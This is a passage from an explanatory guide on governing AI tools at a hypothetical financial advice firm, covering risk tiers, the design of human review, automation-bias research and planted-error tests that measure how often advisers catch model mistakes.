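Each tier comes with minimum controls, which a team can add to but not remove. The invented firm starts with these:

| Tier | Uses | Before launch | In use | Routine re-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | D | People who didn't build the tool test it on past cases, and the head of advice and compliance both approve it | A qualified person checks every output before the client gets it, and the firm keeps full logs | Every six months |
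| Middle | C, E | The team tests it on past cases and compliance approves it | A person checks the figures or approves the trades, and the firm keeps full logs | Every year |
| Low | A, B | The team runs a short trial and its manager approves it | Users correct the errors they notice and report serious ones, and compliance reads a sample | Every year |

Uses in the same tier can need different checks. An error in a letter could do about as much harm as an error in a list of trades, but a human reviewer looks for different things in each.

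Scheduled reviews alone will miss some changes. The FSB notes that firms often start an AI tool in a minor role and extend it to critical work as they become comfortable with it. It describes firms reassessing a use when they decide to scale it up, or after an incident or a drop in performance. The invented firm should also rate a use again when it gets new users, new data, new tools or a new version of the model. B is in the low tier only because advisers treat the library's answers as background. If the firm put the same library on its website, clients could act on a wrong answer without going through an adviser, so B's scores for impact and reliance would both go up.

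E could change tier without any change to its software. Its scores of 2 for autonomy and reliance depend on the adviser's sign-off. If the firm dropped the sign-off after a year of good results, both scores would become 3, the average would rise to 2.5, and E would move into the top tier. The good results would be a fair reason to consider giving the agent more freedom, but the top tier's stricter controls would have to be in place first. For each use, the register should therefore also record how people work with the system, and the person who can remove a sign-off shouldn't be the only one who knows about it.

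Ratings can go down as well as up. The FSB points out that the risks from a complex system may shrink as the technology matures and people understand it better. But a year without a bad pension draft suggests only that errors are rare. An error would still do as much harm, so D keeps its impact score of 3 however good the model becomes. A more accurate model might justify a different kind of review within the top tier, but D should leave that tier only if the job itself changes, for example if the firm restricted it to small withdrawals that the client could reverse.

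### How a low-tier summary can corrupt a top-tier recommendation

The firm scored each use separately, which made A's score too low. It gave meeting summaries the minimum on every factor because the adviser was in the room and can correct them. But the model that drafts recommendations in D also uses those summaries.

Another hypothetical client is 67, has $600,000 in a pension, and wants to withdraw $30,000 a year. The client tells the adviser, "I could live with losing 10%. When my brother lost 30%, he had to sell his house." The model's summary records that the client is comfortable with losses of up to 30%. The rest of the page is accurate, and the adviser, who has four more meetings that day, files the summary without noticing the error.

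A week later the drafting model recommends keeping 75% of the pot in shares and the rest in bonds. If shares fell by 40% and bonds held steady, the pot would lose 30%, which matches the tolerance in the summary. The explanation is clear and the arithmetic is correct, but if the summary had been right, the same calculation would have allowed only 25% in shares.

| | Tolerance in the summary | Tolerance the client stated |
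|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable loss | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the pot in shares | 75% | 25% |
| Pot after shares fall by 40% | $420,000 | $540,000 |
| $30,000 withdrawal as a share of what remains | 7.1% | 5.6% |

D has the strictest controls in the firm, but they could easily fail here. A qualified person checks the draft, but if they check it against the summary, the two will match. Testing the drafting model on past cases wouldn't help either, because the model worked correctly with the information it had.

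The error can spread further if the firm copies the 75% target into the client's record, because the agent in E will follow it. After the fall, shares would make up only about 64% of the pot, so the agent would propose buying another $45,000 to get back to the target. An adviser comparing that trade with the record would have no reason to reject it. The client, who had said that a 10% loss was the limit, would then be putting more money into shares after losing 30%.

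One remedy is to put each input in the same tier as the highest-tier use that depends on it. Doing this for whole summaries would put all 2,000 in the top tier each week. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, most of it spent on summaries that never lead to a pension recommendation.

Applying the rule to particular facts takes less time. A recommendation in D depends on only a few, such as the client's tolerance for loss, planned retirement date, need for income, other savings and dependants. The firm could have the drafting model take these from a short client profile that the adviser has confirmed with the client, instead of from a summary. If confirming the profile took three minutes for each of the 200 drafts, it would take ten hours a week. The summaries could then stay in the low tier as notes for the file, while the facts that someone's pension depends on would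 get top-tier treatment wherever they came from.

The firm will know to do this only if its register records that D draws on A. A team that rated the summaries by reading a few of them would find nothing alarming, because a sentence about tolerance for loss looks no more dangerous than one about the client's holiday.

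## Designing the human review for each tier

The invented firm has decided that a qualified person will check every pension draft before the client gets it. That check could be half an hour with the client's file or a glance at the screen before clicking "approve". Under the FSB's June 2026 draft, oversight is meaningful only if the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to step in. Mills thinks that as people move from doing the work to approving and observing it, firms will need new skills and "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves".

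### Four forms of review

Approval before use means a person reads each output and can stop it before anyone acts on it. The FSB calls this "human-in-the-loop" and thinks it might suit decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Top-tier pension recommendations fit that description well, since a client usually loses little by waiting two more days for a report. Approval also works in the middle tier when the check is short. An adviser might need only three minutes to compare the figures in a letter with the account record.

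Some top-tier decisions should also have a second reviewer. The FSB suggests dual authorisation above a certain value for agents that carry out transactions. For pension advice, irreversibility is probably a better trigger than value, so the invented firm sends every draft that recommends giving up a guaranteed income to a second person. That person should form a view from the client's facts before seeing what the first reviewer decided. Otherwise they will tend to defer to their colleague instead of making an independent judgement.

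Review by exception means a person sees only the cases that a rule or check has flagged. It can save a lot of time, but nobody reviews an error that raises no flag. The FSB gives the example of people stepping in when an output has a low confidence score. Shankar, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objects that such a trigger comes from the system people are supposed to oversee, and wants independence from that system to be a criterion for oversight.

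This is a good objection for language models. The summary that turned a client's 10% tolerance for loss into 30% read as smoothly as the rest of the page, and could easily have had a high confidence score. But a firm can use flags that don't come from the model. For middle-tier letters, ordinary software could compare every figure with the account database and send mismatches to an adviser. It couldn't detect a letter that is misleading despite having correct figures, so someone would still have to read some of the letters it passed.

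In its final guidance, published in October, the FSB wants firms to decide in advance, according to the risk, which situations require an AI agent to stop and get a person's approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). An advice firm could base its triggers on facts in its records, such as the client's age or the size of the withdrawal.

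Sampling after use means a person reads a random share of the outputs that people have already relied on. It comes too late to prevent the errors it finds, so it suits the low tier, where a single error does little harm and the firm mainly wants to know whether the tool is getting worse. It can also check the other forms of review, such as when compliance rereads a few approved pension drafts each month.

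The FSB's draft lists six forms of oversight, which only partly match these four. "Human-on-the-loop" covers stepping in either periodically or when necessary, so a firm that uses the phrase in its policy still has to specify whether anyone reads a random sample. "AI-in-the-loop" means AI helps with the monitoring, for instance by raising alerts for people to act on. "Human-in-command" means people decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its limits. The draft also includes kill switches, for halting or restricting a system, and contestability, which lets customers appeal.

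葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, reports that the final version lists four forms, which do not include kill switches or contestability. The invented firm needs both, although neither involves routine review of outputs. A client who disputes a recommendation should be able to ask someone other than the original reviewer to look at it again.

### Reviewing a pension recommendation step by step

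The draft for the 58-year-old client advised accepting a $400,000 lump sum instead of $2,400 a month for life. A proper review of it might take 30 minutes and go as follows, again with invented figures.

The adviser spends the first eight minutes checking the client's facts against their sources. They open their own meeting notes, the profile the client confirmed and the pension scheme's statement, and leave the model's summary closed. They look up each fact that could change the advice, including the retirement date, other savings, dependants and health. The draft is based on the client working until 65, but according to the meeting notes, the client will stop next year. The adviser could send the draft back now, but by continuing they will find out whether it needs a corrected number or a different recommendation.

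Recomputing the figures takes another five minutes. The adviser uses a calculator that the firm has tested, because a model asked to check its own work may repeat the mistake. With withdrawals starting at 59, the money runs out when the client is about 81, not 98. The adviser also tries growth of 2% a year instead of 4%, and the money then runs out at about 76.

The adviser then spends eight minutes on alternatives. The draft compares three funds for investing the lump sum, but all three require giving up the pension. The real alternatives include keeping the pension, or using the lump sum to buy an annuity, an income guaranteed by an insurer. An insurer quotes $470,000 for an annuity that would pay the same $2,400 a month. The client would therefore accept $400,000 for an income that costs $470,000 to replace.

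The adviser then spends four minutes on the draft's reasons, which are left until now because they might have swayed the earlier checks. The reasons given for the lump sum are that it offers flexibility and lets the client leave money to their children. The adviser looks for each reason in the notes and finds that the client never mentioned an inheritance. The model added that reason, which often appears in reports of this kind.

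A reviewer used to colleagues' drafts may miss this. A junior colleague who was unsure why the client wanted to transfer would probably have left a note asking, but the model's draft has no such note. Reuters reports that the FSB dropped a draft suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that they "do not reason like humans".

The last five minutes are for the decision and the record. The adviser can accept the draft, correct it, or refuse it and write a new recommendation. Here the adviser refuses it, since correcting the retirement date removes the case for the transfer. The record might look like this:

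| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources opened | Meeting notes, confirmed client profile, pension statement, annuity quote |
| Facts corrected | Retirement age changed from 65 to 59. The client said this at the meeting and the summary omitted it |
| Figures recomputed | Money runs out at about 81, or 76 with 2% growth. The draft said 98 |
| Alternatives compared | Keeping the pension; buying an annuity for $470,000 |
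| Reasons removed | Leaving money to children. The client never mentioned it |
| Decision | Refused. New recommendation to keep the pension |
| Follow-up | Missing retirement date reported to the team that runs the summaries |

Recording advisers' corrections helps the firm fix the cause of the error, as well as meet any legal duty to keep records. The FSB suggests tracking when people override an AI's recommendations and using the patterns to improve both the system and the review. If advisers corrected the retirement date in 12 of a week's 200 drafts, the firm should repair the summaries instead of relying on advisers to catch the mistake every time. The record should also include the model's version because, as Mills points out, accountability is harder to trace when models change over time.

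### Who reviews, and who can refuse

For most drafts in the top tier, the first reviewer should be the adviser who met the client. A colleague who wasn't at the meeting can check the arithmetic just as well, but might not notice that a fact is missing. The reviewer needs whatever licence the advice requires, enough knowledge of pensions to have written the recommendation themselves, access to the original sources, and some training in the mistakes this model tends to make.

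That ability can fade. 葉 reports that the FSB's final version warns about deskilling, in which staff who rely too heavily on AI lose their professional skills. An adviser who has spent three years only correcting drafts may no longer know what a good recommendation leaves out. The invented firm could ask each adviser to write one recommendation a quarter without the model, which would take a few hours a year.

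The adviser also needs the authority to refuse a draft and to postpone the client's meeting if the review isn't finished. A manager who disagrees with a refusal should have to review the case personally and sign the result, because the refusal would be only an opinion if the manager could simply release the draft.

Incentives are harder to fix. The invented firm earns its fee only if this client transfers the pension, so an adviser whose bonus depends on that fee loses money by refusing the draft. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. The firm could at least pay advisers the same whichever way the recommendation goes, and count reviewing as working time. It could also choose second reviewers from another team that has no share in the fee.

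The FSB would also assign post-launch monitoring to staff who didn't help design or develop the system. At a firm of this size, that probably means the compliance team.

### How many hours the reviews take

This is the weekly review workload if the hypothetical firm matches the form of review to the tier. The calculation assumes that 40 of the 200 pension drafts recommend giving up a guaranteed income and so need a second reviewer.

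| Use | Form of review | Outputs checked | Minutes each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D. Pension recommendations | Approval before use | 200 | 30 | 100.0 |
| D. Giving up a guaranteed income | Second reviewer | 40 | 20 | 13.3 |
| D. Client profiles | Adviser confirms the facts with the client | 200 | 3 | 10.0 |
| C. Client letters with figures | Approval before use | 1,000 | 3 | 50.0 |
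| E. Rebalancing by an agent | Approval before use | 500 | 3 | 25.0 |
| B. Library answers | 5% sample after use | 250 | 2 | 8.3 |
| A. Meeting summaries | 5% sample after use | 100 | 5 | 8.3 |

The total is about 215 hours, or a little over two hours a week for each adviser if they shared the work equally. Spending five minutes on every output would take 725 hours.

Checking all 5,000 library answers at two minutes each would take about 167 hours. Sampling saves about 158 of those hours, more than enough to give every pension draft its 30-minute review.

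The least certain estimate is the 30 minutes for a pension draft, which is based on the adviser knowing the client and the annuity quote arriving promptly. At 45 minutes each, the 200 drafts would take 150 hours.

Growth is a bigger threat to the plan. If the model lets advisers produce 400 recommendations a week and nobody adds review hours, each draft gets 15 minutes, and the review weakens without anyone deciding it should. The firm could prevent this by limiting the number of drafts to what the available review hours allow. It should also record, for each use, which form of review it chose, why, and what would make it reconsider. The FSB's draft suggests something similar for agents, with triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another.

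### What a 5% sample can and cannot reveal

Suppose 2% of the library's answers are wrong, which comes to 100 a week. A random sample of 250 answers would contain five of them on average, but would usually contain between one and nine, so the firm's estimate of the error rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%. A manager who saw three errors one week and seven the next would have little reason to think anything had changed. Pooling four weeks gives 1,000 answers and usually between 12 and 28 errors. This narrows the estimate to between 1.2% and 2.8%, which is precise enough for the firm to notice if the error rate doubles.

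Even if a sample contains no errors, the library may have given many wrong answers. Each wrong answer has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of missing all *k* wrong answers is about 0.95 to the power *k*. If the library gives advisers 58 wrong answers in a week, the firm still has about a 5% chance of finding none of them.

Small samples are especially likely to miss a rare but serious fault. If the library applies one new pension rule incorrectly in five answers a week, the sample will include at least one of them in only about 23% of weeks. On average, the firm would need more than four weeks to come across the fault, and by then the library would have given over 20 wrong answers. Reading extra answers about pensions and tax would help, but the firm should count these separately because mixing them into the random sample would distort the estimated error rate.

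All these figures assume that the person reading the sample recognises every wrong answer, and reviewers don't. The true position is therefore somewhat worse.

Sampling doesn't suit the top tier. A 5% sample of the pension drafts would cover ten a week, and each bad draft would have a 95% chance of reaching the client unreviewed.

### How wealth managers and banks describe their reviews

Carson Group, an American wealth manager, describes something close to approval before use. Its chief strategy officer, Dani Fava, said the firm makes no decisions automatically and everything it delivers to clients is subject to human review, according to InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* (2025). "Subject to" could mean that a person reads every item or only that a person may. A client would probably assume the former.

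JPMorganChase told the FSB that it was adapting its governance to agents. It listed practices including limits on what an agent may do, "escalation boundaries" for higher-risk actions, circuit breakers, ways for people to override the agent, and clear human accountability. This sounds more like review by exception, with people stepping in when an agent reaches a boundary. Because the bank sets the boundaries itself, the arrangement could meet much of Shankar's objection, as long as the agent doesn't also decide whether it has reached a boundary.

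The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a case study from the FSB's report in which a bank uses an agent to propose rules for detecting card fraud. The bank's fraud team reviews and approves every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though this doesn't show how much the human approval contributed.

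The bank's choice of what to review is a more useful example. Its system monitors more than 80 million signals a day, according to 葉, so nobody could approve each alert. People can instead approve a rule once, before the system applies it millions of times. For rebalancing, the invented firm could similarly have an adviser approve each client's target mix with particular care. But a bad rule can also cause harm each time it is applied, so reviewing a rule should take far more than three minutes.

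These are the firms' own accounts, and firms with weak reviews are less likely to volunteer one. InvestmentNews also cites a July 2025 industry survey in which 40% of firms had formally adopted AI tools for internal use but only 15% had policies on how employees used AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives UK firms a better basis for comparison, with examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn partly from its supervisory work.

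### Signs of a review that exists only on paper

A firm that logs its reviews can look for several warning signs:

- approvals within seconds, or faster than anyone could read the draft
- dozens of drafts with no edits, or with edits only to the wording
- no refusals over a long period
- source documents that the reviewer never opened
- the same comment on different clients' drafts
- a burst of approvals just before a deadline.

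An adviser who approves 12 pension drafts in four hours has spent too little time on reviews that should take six. The FSB suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also suggests investigating overrides that point to a widespread problem with the agent, since a reviewer who rejects nearly everything may be right about the model.

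A lack of refusals is harder to interpret because the drafts may be good. If 5% of pension drafts contain an error serious enough to justify refusal, an adviser who reviews about 25 drafts a quarter, or two a week, has a 28% chance of seeing no such error in a quarter. A quarter without refusals is therefore only weak evidence that the adviser is missing errors. Over a year, or 100 drafts, the chance falls to about 0.6%, so an adviser who still hasn't refused any is very probably missing errors.

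The signs stop working if the firm turns them into targets. Advisers who know that the system flags approvals under ten minutes can leave the draft open while they answer email, and advisers who need to show edits can change a few adjectives. It is better to use the signs to decide whose work to check. If an adviser's record looks suspicious, compliance can review three of the adviser's approved drafts again from the original sources.

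## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A log can show that an adviser opened the right documents and spent half an hour on a pension draft, but not whether the adviser would have noticed a mistake. The catch rate, *c*, measures this as the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and stops. If ten drafts are wrong and the adviser stops seven, *c* is 70%. The invented firm plans to spend about 215 hours a week on review, so it has good reason to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

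### The argument that human review gives false comfort

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies on public-sector algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some let officials override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that these policies all share two flaws.

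One problem with human oversight is that people are bad at it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release.

Requiring a reviewer also makes a faulty tool look safe to adopt, and shifts the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the people who had run the investigation. The equivalent at an advice firm would be blaming the adviser who signed the draft rather than the manager who bought the model and allowed five minutes to review the draft.

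Green says much of this also applies outside government. One reply is that the evidence is mixed, not uniformly bad. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes this view and tries to identify when oversight succeeds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for the reviewer: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. An adviser who earns commission on transfers and has no meeting notes probably fails at least two of these. The reply seems fair to me, but a firm still has to show that its own reviewers meet the conditions and that meeting them is enough.

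A stronger reply, at least for investment advice, is that the reviewer may know things the model doesn't, like the adviser who heard the 58-year-old client talk about stopping work next year. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Green anticipates this reply, though, and cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasised. An adviser may know the retirement date and still not think of it while reading a fluent page about investment growth.

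Green would keep people involved, but agencies would have to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. An advice firm has no public to approve its software, and the law may require human review whether or not it has been shown to work, but the firm can still ask for that evidence.

### Why people check less when a system is usually right

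*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by signing a draft that contradicts their own notes. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an adviser might never ask about a client's debts because the model's checklist showed no warnings.

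*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. They drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load.

A good system can make its reviewers worse, partly because checking takes the same effort every time but is useful only when the output is wrong. Suppose an adviser reviews 100 pension drafts a year. If 20% are wrong, the adviser finds a problem every two or three weeks and has a reason to keep looking. If 1% are wrong, the year's only bad draft may arrive after eleven months of checks that found nothing. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel" and screen résumés less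 well because they trust a high-performing AI too much.

Wrong advice can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy, even when they are very experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had simulated the AI, and it wasn't a language model.

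People don't always defer to AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job, some with no AI, some with a "fair" AI and some with an AI that took gender and nationality into account. Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the AI. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

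Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. A firm therefore can't assume its reviewers are good just because they often disagree with the model.

### Experiments on people working with models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. This meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 compares people working with an AI against people alone and the AI alone. It uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be combined.

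People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose between set options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text, the average effect was positive but not clearly different from zero.

Humans and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when the human was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study, the AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

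I think this is the most useful result for an advice firm. It suggests giving reviewers the parts of the job where they have an advantage, such as knowing the client, and using ordinary software for the arithmetic. It also suggests that review may add less as models improve, except where the reviewer has information the model lacks. The experiments mostly predate the use of language models at work, and few resemble checking a ten-page report.

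More recent trials used language models, mostly with doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

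The closest parallel to reviewing client letters is a study by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four, as Medical Economics reports. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, according to Epocrates, yet 75% of the participants thought the drafts were safe. Advisers would probably express similar confidence if their firm asked whether they trusted their own reviews.

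Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

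### What we know about bankers and investors

There seems to be no published experiment in which financial advisers check recommendations drafted by a language model. The closest is a study that Yang and colleagues ran at a large German savings bank. Its AI was a neural network that predicted with 73% accuracy whether personal loans would default. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers made the final decision on whether to recommend investing. The researchers then drew some of these recommendations for payment and paid ten euros for each correct one.

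The bankers moved towards the AI's recommendations but still disagreed with about 30% of them. Their final advice was about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). So giving bankers the final say did no clear harm, but there is no sign that it improved accuracy.

The bank then gave the advice to real customers, who followed it more closely when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they did so out of emotional trust, not because they believed the advice was better. The customers gained from this because the advice was good on average. But if an adviser signs a bad pension draft without checking it, the signature may make the client more likely to follow it. The client as well as the firm would then have the false comfort that Green describes.

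A firm shouldn't count on clients to catch errors the adviser misses. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants were told it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) warns that retail investors may lack the expertise to spot subtle errors.

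Other research on financial advice is less direct. For example, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) measured whether people said they would rely on AI advice, not whether they did.

### Which remedies work

Only some of the usual remedies have a measured effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested model answers with an explanation, with sources, with both and with neither. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single overall piece of AI advice with advice broken down by type of data, with and without explanations. It measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Neither study was about financial advisers.

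| Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the model's answer | Less over-reliance, but no figure given | *Trusting the Tool*; Green |
| Sources only | When the model was wrong, people were right 31.8% of the time, against 21.8% with neither sources nor an explanation | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* |
| Explanation only | 17.2% on the same measure, so worse than nothing | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* |
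| Breaking the advice down and explaining it | Appropriate reliance of 66.9%, against 61.8% | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* |
| Showing the AI's confidence | No significant effect on average | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Limiting volume | No measurement | Research on attention makes it plausible |
| Feedback on misses | No measurement | Participants asked for it in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues |

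Showing sources has the clearest benefit, but people still accepted or gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time. When an explanation was added to the sources, people avoided a wrong answer only 23.1% of the time, which removed most of the gain. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutors and lay people, also found that written reasoning made people rely more on wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages did not. Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check, according to *Trusting the Tool*. For a pension draft, this favours linking each figure to the page it came from over adding a persuasive paragraph about why the transfer makes sense.

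Breaking advice down improved the results, but all four groups still scored below 75% for appropriate reliance. Someone who accepted every piece of advice without reading it would have scored 75%, because that was the AI's own accuracy. This shows that reviewers can easily do worse than accepting everything, but it doesn't justify blind acceptance for pensions, where a wrong "yes" can cost far more than a wrong "no".

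Deciding first takes little enough time that advisers could try it without a precise estimate. Before opening the draft, the adviser would write down "keep" or "transfer" and the main reason. At two minutes each, this would take under seven hours a week for all 200 drafts. It would also record what the adviser thought before the model could influence them.

Flagging uncertainty works only if the flags appear on the wrong answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The study estimated a nearly 10% chance that someone would rely on a wrong answer from GPT-4o because of its confident wording, and a 40% chance for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. A draft without a warning may therefore be more dangerous when it comes from a system that sometimes gives warnings than from one that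 never does, because the adviser will find the lack of a warning reassuring.

The case for limiting volume rests on the finding that people check less under load. I'd still cap the number of drafts per adviser, since a tired reviewer seems unlikely to do better. Feedback is also promising, because the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they couldn't judge the AI's performance, or their own, without knowing how decisions turned out. But a bad pension transfer may take 20 years to show, so an adviser could retire before learning of any error they missed.

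### How to run a planted-error test

A firm can get both a catch rate and quick feedback by placing known errors among real drafts. This adapts the design of the patient-message study to live work, so the firm has to make certain that no planted error reaches a client. The invented firm runs the test on its pension drafts for ten weeks:

1. Compliance collects mistakes from past drafts, such as a wrong retirement date, a missing debt or an invented reason, and writes similar ones.
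2. It picks 50 of the 100 advisers at random and, for each, one genuine draft that is due for review. It sets the original aside and puts one error into a copy. The client's records stay as they are, so a careful reviewer can find the error.
3. A pension specialist who isn't taking part confirms that the error would change the advice and that the adviser's sources reveal it.
4. The firm's software locks the copy. The adviser can't see the lock, but the systems that send letters, update client records and place orders all reject the copy. The firm tests this with a dummy client first.
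5. The adviser reviews the copy in the normal queue. All advisers know that tests take place, but not when, and they know not to discuss a draft with the client before its release.
6. As soon as the adviser approves, corrects or refuses the copy, the software withdraws it, reveals the error and returns the original for a genuine review.
7. At the end of each day, someone outside the advice team accounts for every planted copy. If one is missing, the firm stops the test and holds all messages to that client.

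Five copies a week among 200 drafts is few enough that advisers won't expect one every time. The 50 reviews take 25 hours at 30 minutes each, plus the time to prepare the errors.

The firm should decide in advance what counts as a catch. If an adviser rejects a draft for its tone without noticing that the retirement date is wrong, the client is safe only by luck, and the firm records a miss with a note.

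It also needs to count false alarms, because an adviser who refused every draft would have a catch rate of 100%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person has to tell real problems from harmless variation. The invented firm therefore has two specialists confirm that another 50 drafts, with no planted errors, are sound. If advisers refuse four of them, the false alarm rate is 8%. The share of drafts that advisers accept can't distinguish missed errors from false alarms, though *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as a common measure in research on reliance.

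### What 35 catches out of 50 mean

Suppose the advisers catch 35 of the 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 35/50, or 70%. With so few errors, luck matters a lot, so the firm should also calculate a 95% interval. A method that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate of 0.7, *n* is the number of errors, 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.738 ± 0.133)/1.077, or about 56% to 81%. If the firm ran the same test many times, roughly 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

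If ten of a week's 200 drafts had serious errors, reviewers who caught 70% of them would miss three. At the ends of the interval, they would miss about two or four. Planting 200 errors instead of 50 would narrow the interval to 63–76% if the catch rate stayed at 70%.

The total can hide large differences between types of error. The firm's invented results look like this:

| Type of error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
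|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Invented reason | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Missing or outdated client fact | 18 | 8 | 44% |

Advisers are good at checking the information on the page but much worse at noticing when something is missing. The estimate in the last row is uncertain, with an interval from about 25% to 66%, but the firm should look there first. It could add a field to the review form where the adviser must enter the client's retirement date from the meeting notes.

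The test can't rank individual advisers, because each of the 50 saw only one planted error and so has a catch rate of either 0% or 100%. A manager who disciplined the 15 who missed theirs would mostly be punishing bad luck, and would teach everyone to try to spot the tests.

The firm could use later tests to compare remedies, for example by having half of the advisers decide before they open the draft. With 50 errors in each group, the difference between catch rates of 70% and 80% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Reliably detecting a true difference of ten points would take around 290 errors per group, or over two years of testing at a total of five errors a week. Pooling results with other firms that use the same software would be quicker.

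### Why planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones

The 70% figure describes errors that compliance planted, and the model's own errors may be different. A planted error is often easier to see because it contradicts the rest of the draft. If someone changes the retirement age from 59 to 65 in one sentence, the projection two pages later may still start at 59. When the model gets the age wrong, it usually bases the projection and the reasons on the same wrong age, so the draft is consistent.

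The past errors that compliance can copy are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones somebody noticed. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), which tested language models on financial queries in India, suggests what the missing errors might be. The worst cases by money at stake included answers with misleading labels and answers that left out a condition specific to the investor. One such omission overstated a credit by 16,484 rupees on a single redemption (the cashing in of a holding). A reviewer who only redid the sums could miss errors like these, because the arithmetic may be correct even when it answers the wrong question.

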